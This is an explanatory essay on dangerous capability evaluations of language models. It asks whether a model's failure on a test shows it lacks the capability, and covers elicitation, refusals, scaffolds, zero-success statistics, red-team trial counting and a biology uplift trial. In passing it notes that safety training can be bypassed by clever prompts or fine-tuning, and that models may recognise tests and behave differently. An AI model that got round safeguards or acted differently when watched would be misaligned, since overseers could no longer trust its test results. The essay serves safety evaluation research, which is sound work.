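# Can a dangerous capability missing from today's AI models be assumed missing from future ones?

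## What it means to say a model lacks a capability

AI developers, government institutes and outside laboratories test AI models for skills that could do serious harm, such as hacking, deceiving people or helping to make weapons. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and most of them examine large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a passage by training on vast amounts of text. As a result of this training, they can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Here, a *capability* is something a model can do when people properly prompt, equip or train it for the task. A *finding of absence* is a conclusion by testers that a model lacks a given capability.

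*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind assesses whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. The company writes a set of tasks that stand in for some kind of misuse and tries to get its model to score highly on them. It also sets a *capability threshold*, a level of skill at which misuse could occur, and ties it to a score. Typically, the company then argues that the model needs no safeguards against that misuse because it lacks the capabilities needed for it. The paper calls this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

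When testers find that a model lacks a capability, they have tested one version of it, with particular instructions and tools, for a limited time. Whoever relies on the finding has to decide how widely it applies, and usually extends it to users who will try harder than the testers did, perhaps to people who will retrain the model, and often, more by habit than by argument, to the next model. Shah and colleagues warn against part of this. They call it naive to assume that no outsider could cause harm with a model because one's own attempts failed, since a bad actor may put in much more effort.

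### Four claims in one sentence

"The model cannot do it" can stand for at least four claims, here in rising order of strength:

1. The model failed this test.
2. The model would fail under any reasonable effort to make it succeed.
3. Nobody could cheaply train the model to succeed.
4. Later models will fail too.

Roughly speaking, each claim implies the ones above it in the list. For example, a cheaply retrained copy is itself a later model, so if later models will fail, cheap retraining will not help. No claim implies the ones below it, as the example of school arithmetic shows.

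Suppose testers give a model 200 questions of the form "What is 23 + 34?" and it gets six right. The model failed this test, but it might get 190 right if a colleague put a few solved sums before each question or asked for the working before the answer. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model would fail despite any reasonable effort to get correct answers. To support that claim, testers would need to try many prompts, say fifty phrasings with and without solved examples, and find that the model still fails.

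Even if no prompt gets a model to add correctly, training might. To find out, testers have to train the model on a few thousand solved sums and then test it on sums it has not seen. If it still fails, they have strong evidence about this model, but next year's model, larger and trained on different data, may add perfectly well. No further work on the present model could rule that out. Ruling it out would take evidence from a series of models over time, or some reason to think that whatever causes the failure will still be present in later models.

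Shah and colleagues assume that if computing power and research effort grow gradually, the general capabilities of later models will not make large sudden jumps. They call this assumption approximate continuity. It gives some reason to expect intermediate stages before a dangerous skill arrives, but those stages could pass quickly, because they explicitly assume no limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time.

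The claim a decision-maker needs depends on the decision. A company that offers a model through its own website for three months, with no way for customers to retrain it, can mostly rely on the model having failed when testers made a reasonable effort to elicit the capability. If the company publishes the model's parameters, so that anyone can run or retrain it (an *open-weight model*), it needs to know whether cheap retraining would give the model the capability. A regulator who exempts a whole class of systems for five years based on today's tests is assuming that later models will lack the capability too.

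### How developers make a language model

These claims are not equivalent because of how models are made. Developers start with a network that has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first and largest training run, they feed it text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Nobody specifies in advance which abilities should result, so the model may develop any ability that helps with prediction, including ones nobody wanted.

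*Post-training* is all the training after that first run. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. In a common version, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Post-training includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a chosen task or set of examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its parameters.

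A trained network cannot hold a conversation by itself. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that the function at the core of a language model takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software has to cut the user's text into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token. Commercial products add hidden instructions, filters, and sometimes tools, such as a program that runs the code the model writes. The software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps is called its *scaffold*. Harding and Sharadin count everything around the network as conditions of the test, not part of the model, because testers vary it. They make an exception for very complex scaffolds, which in their view amount to a new model.

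A new ability can come from a larger pretraining run, from post-training, or from someone else's fine-tuning after release. A model can also seem to gain an ability months after it was tested, with no change to its parameters, because someone gives it a better scaffold or a better-worded instruction. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which language models did significantly better on a well-known set of abstract puzzles after researchers changed only how the input was split into tokens. When testers report that a model lacks a capability, readers therefore need to know which stage of the model they tested and what scaffold, instructions and input format they used.

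### Performance and competence

Failing at a task does not always show an inability to do it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker actually uses it. Cognitive scientists have since applied the distinction to other capacities. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. The paper argues that researchers readily ask whether a language model has succeeded at a task without the underlying competence, but rarely ask whether it has failed despite having that competence.

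In the best-known example, language models have often miscounted the letters in the word "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) traces the failure to tokens. The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. Test formats can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. On this test, a model that has had only its initial training may be unable to answer in the required format yet assign a higher probability to the right completion. The same work notes that comparisons with people are often unequal, since the human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

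One objection is that the distinction between competence and performance may not apply to machines. Linguists have theories of what human speakers' underlying knowledge consists of, but according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), even whether language models can serve as models of linguistic competence depends on disputed theoretical assumptions. If nobody can define a model's competence separately from its behavior, any failure can be dismissed as a lapse of performance, and no test could count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

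*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) acknowledges the debate and suggests a way to separate competence from performance. Competence would be the information in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance would be its behaviour when prompted. Testers can measure those probabilities, but this approach suits grammar better than hacking, because a long attack on a computer network is not a sentence whose probability they can simply look up.

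A more general answer is to compare explanations for the failure. According to *Deflating Deflationism*, a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Testers therefore have to consider the ordinary obstacles, and anyone who claims the model has the ability despite the failure has to name an obstacle, and preferably remove it and show that the model then succeeds. With these requirements, the distinction seems to survive the objection, at least for practical purposes.

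### Capability and propensity

A model may be able to do something and still not do it. A *propensity* is how often a model does something of its own accord in given circumstances. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but doesn't. A tester who asks once, gets a refusal and records an inability has mistaken a low propensity for a missing capability.

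Even when a model refuses nothing, its score can reflect both what it is able to do and what it is inclined to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a hypothetical system with high communication skills and little tendency to manipulate people. Such a system may do poorly on persuasion tasks because of its habits, not a lack of skill. The paper's experiments covered traits such as risk aversion and a tendency to give opinions on subjects beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in task scores.

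Testers also cannot infer what a model tends to do from what it can do, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure while giving them access to harmful tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Some developers' documents now treat the two separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on propensities, though so far it contains only one assessment, which tests whether the model contradicts what it has learned.

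The difference between capability and propensity matters when a model appears to lack a capability, because a propensity can be much easier to change. A user may be able to shift it in seconds with a new instruction. Evidence that a model usually declines to help an attacker does not support a safety argument that it cannot help.

### What it would take to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". In their full version, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, scaffold and so on), it reliably succeeds at X across many questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. The later *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the rough version as its definition.

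Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, and they don't mean the word as a claim about the model's inner life. If the model is trying, its output should change when a part of the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. In their example, which is again addition, a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct sum, but it will still give 57 if 23 is replaced by 24, so it was repeating a number and not adding. Its correct answer is therefore no evidence that it can add, and by the same reasoning a refusal, or an answer to some other question, is no evidence that it can't.

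To test for a capability, the tester poses many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. Success under one good set of conditions is enough to establish the capability, whereas its absence has to hold under every set of conditions, and testers only ever try some of them. Testers may also have few attempts to judge from, since a model that declines nine questions out of ten leaves only a tenth of the data. Harding and Sharadin advise caution where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also note that for some harmful outputs, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the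 model produces them, so the standard for "reliably" has to vary with the danger.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences makes a model produce hate speech far less often. But Harding and Sharadin see reasons to think the ability usually survives: the safety training changes the model little compared with its initial training, clever prompts get around it, and a little fine-tuning easily undoes it. On their analysis, the model tries less often but would still succeed as before if it tried.

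On one definition, a model has a capability if it would succeed at the task if it tried. Its proponents concede a counterexample. If safety training worked perfectly, a model would never try to produce hate speech, whatever anyone typed. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so it would keep the capability under this definition, but most people would say that the training had removed it. Philosophers know the problem from human cases, such as someone who would dance if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. The proposed fix is to also require that some action leading to the result be practically available. For a text-only model, availability would depend on how probable the relevant strings of text are.

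How much a tester should worry about the difference between a model that never tries a task and one that can't do it depends on who will have the model. The difference doesn't matter for a customer who can only type prompts, but someone who can retrain the model might get it to do the task after an afternoon's work. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new model, although they allow that if very little training suffices, this is indirect evidence that the original had the ability all along. For safety purposes, it seems better to count whatever a little training would bring out as part of what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin similarly hold that a model behind a perfect filter lacks the ability as deployed but keeps it in general, and the general ability is what matters if the parameters ever leave the developer's control.

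### An early warning about old failures

None of this analysis applies to later models. Before dangerous capability evaluations became routine, Bowman (2021) criticized the tendency to assume that later models will fail where current ones do. He argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, had grown so wary of hype that they were making false claims about what the best systems could not do.

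His main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They automatically added misleading material to the passages in a reading test, and systems that did well on the original test did badly on the altered one. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that version, halving the gap to a perfect score. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", often without mentioning which systems had failed.

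Careful analysis is slow, so published findings about what language models can't do may describe outdated models even when nobody has been careless. Bowman sampled ten language-model analysis papers at random from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone who surveyed the literature would thus have compared the newest systems' successes with their predecessors' weaknesses. The difference between older and newer models could be large. On one small test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of very similar design, reached 96%.

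Some tests were also designed to make models fail. Researchers had begun to build test sets by asking people to find questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score close to zero on that set, and similar models will score badly, however capable they are. Bowman called absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of capability. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

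He did not intend a matching rule for successes, and explained in a footnote that developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next while trying to eliminate failures. A published failure therefore gives developers something to fix. This is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone reading a finding today that models lack a capability, though it applies less directly to skills that developers would rather their models did not have. Even so, companies do try to make their models better at programming, which requires many of the same skills as hacking.

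The systems in Bowman's examples are now obsolete, and his evidence concerned reading tests and did not cover weapons or deception. He also did not think that every failure goes away by itself. In particular, he saw no reason to expect larger scale to satisfactorily resolve social bias in language systems.

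## Designing a test and reading zero successes

Testers can rarely try out a dangerous capability directly, for example by letting a model attack a working power station. They instead choose a *proxy task*, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual steps. Testers list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform them, and take some action, such as holding back the release, if it succeeds. If the model fails, what testers can conclude depends on how closely the proxy task resembles the dangerous one and how many times the model tried.

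### From a harm to a task

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for hacking. It begins with a risk model, which names an attacker, a means of attack and a target. In its example, a technical non-expert uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the system would make this person as effective as the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weakened program or computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers then run the model alone or with a person overseeing it, or they measure *uplift*, how much better people do at the task with the model than without it.

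Each step replaces a broad claim with a narrower one, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down the assumption behind each replacement. For example, a poor score on the exercises shows that a model is poor at finding real weaknesses only if the exercises and test conditions are representative of the real world. Developers should support this assumption with evidence from experts or from experiments with human players. Nobody can list every new kind of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release to cover new kinds.

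Human players also provide a baseline. A decision-maker can't use a bare score of 12%, but can use the finding that the model scored no higher than an apprentice. A baseline can reveal a bad test, too. If experienced security engineers also fail an exercise, perhaps because the instructions are misleading, the model's failure is very weak evidence about its skill.

A proxy can still be too narrow. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that people in less constrained settings may find approaches the testers never tried, and treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that the capabilities testers want to measure are hard to separate from one another. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it mishandled a file, and succeed a month later once someone has fixed its file handling.

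Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such failures incidental. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may be able to do a task and still get stuck on a fragile menu or a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They propose running a few long tasks in real settings and letting a person step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the skill being tested. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, because it forgot where certain credentials were. An automated pass-or-fail test, with nobody to step in, might well have recorded the agent as unable to do the task. But a single run under favourable conditions shows little about reliability, so this kind of test is much better for showing that a model has a capability than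 for showing that it lacks one.

The format of the questions also matters. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically. Open-ended questions are harder to write and grade, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, of what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute, argue that they give a much more complete picture of a model's capabilities. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right by guessing, and testers need a lot of questions to tell that apart from 30%.

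### Partial credit and a ladder of difficulty

On a pass-or-fail test, a model that stops at the first step gets the same zero as one that stops just short of the end. Testers can avoid this by dividing the task into milestones and giving credit for each. If an attack has six stages, and last year's model completed one while this year's completes five, both fail the task, but it would be a mistake to treat the two failures alike.

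Partial credit can understate what a model can do, though, because testers write the milestones with one route in mind. A model that does the stages in another order, or finds a way around one, loses credit for a task it could have finished. If testers then multiply the success rates of the stages to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task, the estimate will tend to be too low, making the model look safer than it is. Milestones work best for tasks that can be completed in only one way.

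Testers can also build a series of separate tasks, from very easy to fully realistic. For hacking, the easiest might be spotting a famous flaw in twenty lines of code, and the hardest might be taking over a defended company network. Failing the easiest task is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than failing the hardest, because a model that could take over the network would almost certainly spot the flaw. A capable model could fail the hardest task because it misread an instruction, ran out of time or had bad luck hours into the attempt.

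Goemans and colleagues use similar logic when they tell developers to evaluate the easiest risk models, where the least sophisticated skills are enough to cause harm. If a system cannot enable even these, they think another area of high concern is unlikely.

The bottom rung has to be necessary for the dangerous task and easy for a capable model. A task that is easy for people may be hard for a model. For example, language models that miscount the letters in "strawberry" can still write a competent essay, so letter-counting would be a poor bottom rung for a test of essay writing. Passing the bottom rung is only weak evidence of danger, but an easier skill that testers expect to appear before the dangerous one (a *precursor capability*) can give early warning.

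### What zero successes rule out

Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
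|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/*n* is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The upper limit is the highest success rate that the results don't rule out, not a best guess at the model's actual rate. A model with a 25% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't rule out that rate.

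Testers can also use the formula to work out how many attempts they need. A model with a 1% success rate fails 300 times in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has the same chance. Whether a 1% limit on the success rate is reassuring therefore depends on whether an attacker can easily make that many attempts and tell which one worked.

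Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment never causes the effect, and recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply almost unchanged to AI tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. For a safety decision, overstating the frequency is probably better than understating it.

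Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a widely cited test, has 520 prompts. If a model gives harmful output on one prompt in a hundred, the chance of seeing none across all 520 is only 0.5%. That chance rises to 59.4% if the rate is one in a thousand, and to 94.9% if it is one in ten thousand. A test that finds no harmful output is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Readers need the counts to work this out, but Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both events and trials in nine public disclosures about frontier models.

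### From a failed test to a probability

The upper limit applies to a model's success rate on the test. A decision-maker usually wants to know how likely it is that a model that failed the test has the capability anyway. Calculating this also requires estimates of how likely the capability seemed before the test and how often the test detects it in models that have it.

Suppose the odds beforehand are even, the test detects 70% of capable models, and no incapable model ever passes. Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 500 capable ones, 350 pass and 150 fail. All 500 incapable ones fail. That makes 650 failures, of which 150 come from capable models, so a model that has failed still has a 23% chance of being capable. In general, with prior probability π and detection rate *d*, the chance that remains is

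π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)].

The same kind of calculation shows how much a failure on different rungs of the ladder of difficulty lowers the chance that a model is capable. Suppose the tester starts at 50%, as if there were 500 capable and 500 incapable models. If 98% of the capable models and half of the incapable ones pass the bottom rung, 10 capable and 250 incapable models fail, so a model that fails has about a 4% chance of being capable. If only 30% of the capable models and none of the incapable ones pass the top rung, 350 capable and 500 incapable models fail, so a model that fails has a 41% chance of being capable, not much below the initial 50%.

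These results depend heavily on the detection rate. Kaur recommends measuring it, rather than guessing, by running the test on a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but according to Kaur almost none report how often their test succeeds on one. If the model under examination recognises the test and behaves differently, which the control may not do, the rate measured on the control will be too high for that model.

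The probability of danger that a developer can accept after testing depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, one failure on the 70% test lowers them only to 3 to 10. Failures on four such tests would lower them enough, since 0.3^4 is about 0.008, but only if the tests are independent.

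### When attempts are not independent

Attempts at a test often fail for the same reason. In the worst case, a fault in the scaffold breaks every run, and 300 failures provide no more information than one. More often, attempts fall into related groups, such as many tries at each of a few tasks or many paraphrases of each of a few prompts.

Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For 12 tasks with 25 attempts each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 attempts then carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to over 3%. This is a rough approximation, and Kaur recommends that formal reports use a statistical model of the dependence.

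Safety failures also tend to cluster. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the failures. Three safe answers to a single prompt are very weak evidence of safety, because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in five will still give three safe answers about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

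Readers also need to know what the testers counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users face.

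Skilled attackers adapt, which again changes how trials are counted. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each written in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting afresh with another operator or random seed. Even one such trial can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, an unsafe model gives harmful output once in a thousand prompts from a fixed list, and an acceptable one half as often. A failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to the fixed list. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them for a real campaign. It still seems right that a few good, separate attempts to break a model can be better than thousands of mediocre ones.

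### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in the test

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow this gap by measuring more than whether each query succeeds or fails. A query that has never drawn a harmful answer may still have a small probability of drawing one, say one in 10,000, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, when the harmful answer is one specific text, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to that text's tokens.

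Testers then use only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. With 1,000 queries, they can see how the probability grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that this growth will often continue in a regular way. Jones and colleagues turn each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

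For their main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to get instructions out of Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then checked them against the actual results. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have missed by far more, though most of the probabilities were tiny.

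These experiments mainly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

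They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and because the line is fitted to only ten queries, an unlucky sample can skew it. If a model can produce dangerous instructions but nearly always refuses, the method can extrapolate from its small but measurable probability of answering, but if it can't produce them, there may be nothing to extrapolate from. Text probabilities are also a poor fit for long tasks such as hacking. The forecasts are therefore more useful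 for estimating a model's propensity to do something than for showing that it lacks the capability.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A common fear about biological weapons is that a model would help an untrained person do laboratory work, and testing this requires people and a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using language models. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, which would have blocked some answers.

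Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and did not together form a complete working process. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

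Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

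The trial had little power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the same Bayesian calculation as earlier, someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%.

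The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval includes 1 and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the results, so this doesn't prove uplift, but it makes a very large uplift, such as tenfold, look unlikely for novices like these with models like these.

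Measures of partial progress showed a clearer advantage for participants who used language models, and a report of the main endpoint alone would have left these results out. Language model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although they did slightly worse on one preset milestone, virus production. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other participants, and they did so about six days sooner.

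The trial also tested how well participants used the models. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Better training or a better interface might have produced more uplift from the same models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The finding reflects the models available in mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so neither had much time to affect the outcome. Developers can also fix some of the problems that held the novices back. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. When the paper came out in February 2026, Hong and colleagues cited a newer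 biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis and laboratory protocols.

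## Giving the model enough tools, time and attempts

Testers, like the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, can fail to get the best out of a model, for instance by writing a poor prompt or stopping it too early. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without it, testers can't conclude from a failed test that the model would fail under every reasonable attempt.

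The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, summarises its checklist for this work in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025). Researchers measure a baseline, run a small pilot study and fix glaring failures. They then check that the model uses its tools properly, try every prompting technique that might help, and record what didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat it. The protocol also warns against data leakage. If testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the prompts may end up containing hints, so testers need separate practice tasks.

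How hard testers should try to elicit a capability depends partly on which users they are worried about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. A test meant to cover a well-funded criminal group needs more elicitation than one meant to cover a curious teenager.

### Refusals, prompts and scaffolds

A model's refusal to do a task is no evidence that it can't do it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) examined 6,390 runs, in which nine anonymous models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. One model did not engage with the exercise in about 30% of its 710 attempts. It mostly typed refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times across all its attempts. A table of scores would have shown these runs as ordinary failures. To reduce refusals,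 testers can explain in the prompt that the exercise is authorised, try known ways around the safety training, or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse.

Testers can also change the prompt, for example by asking the model to plan, to split the task into parts or to write out its reasoning before it acts. But a new prompt can also lower performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, cites an experiment in which software automatically improved the scaffold around a model. The researchers measured the effect of each part on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, while the new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. Testers therefore need to compare each change with the baseline instead of assuming that a more elaborate prompt is better.

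For long tasks, the model also needs tools and a scaffold. In a common scaffold, the model writes down what it plans to do, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the output and repeats. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect performance. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 33.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. It also found that more complicated scaffolds were not reliably better.

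Scaffolds also differ in which tasks they help with. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model under five scaffolds. The model solved 147 software issues under the best scaffold and another 37 under at least one of the others, for a total of 184. Some of those 37 may be due to luck, since five runs under a single scaffold would probably also solve more issues in total than any one run. Even so, trying two or three quite different scaffolds seems better than refining one.

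### How much elicitation can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed post-training enhancements, which included prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and some fine-tuning that needed little computing. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with *C*′ performs without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

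Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. For example, showing a model a few solved examples was worth more than 26 times the training compute on one set of language tasks, though less on others. Asking it to reason step by step was worth more than 9 times the compute on many tests. Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in each one. Many enhancements help only with particular tasks, so a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute.

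AISI's 2025 protocol still gave a range of five to twenty times. More recent estimates tend to compare scores directly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

The scaffold seems to matter less for newer models, at least on this test. In the survey's figures, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that the extra gain from complex scaffolds generally shrinks as models improve. One reason may be that a model already scoring 75% has less room to improve. A model judged to lack a capability is failing the relevant tasks and has plenty of room to improve, so these results don't justify skipping the work on scaffolds. The token budget, by contrast, has mattered more for newer models.

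### Raising the token budget

A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Testers set one to control costs, and for a long time a small budget had little effect on results. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly used extra tokens without making progress.

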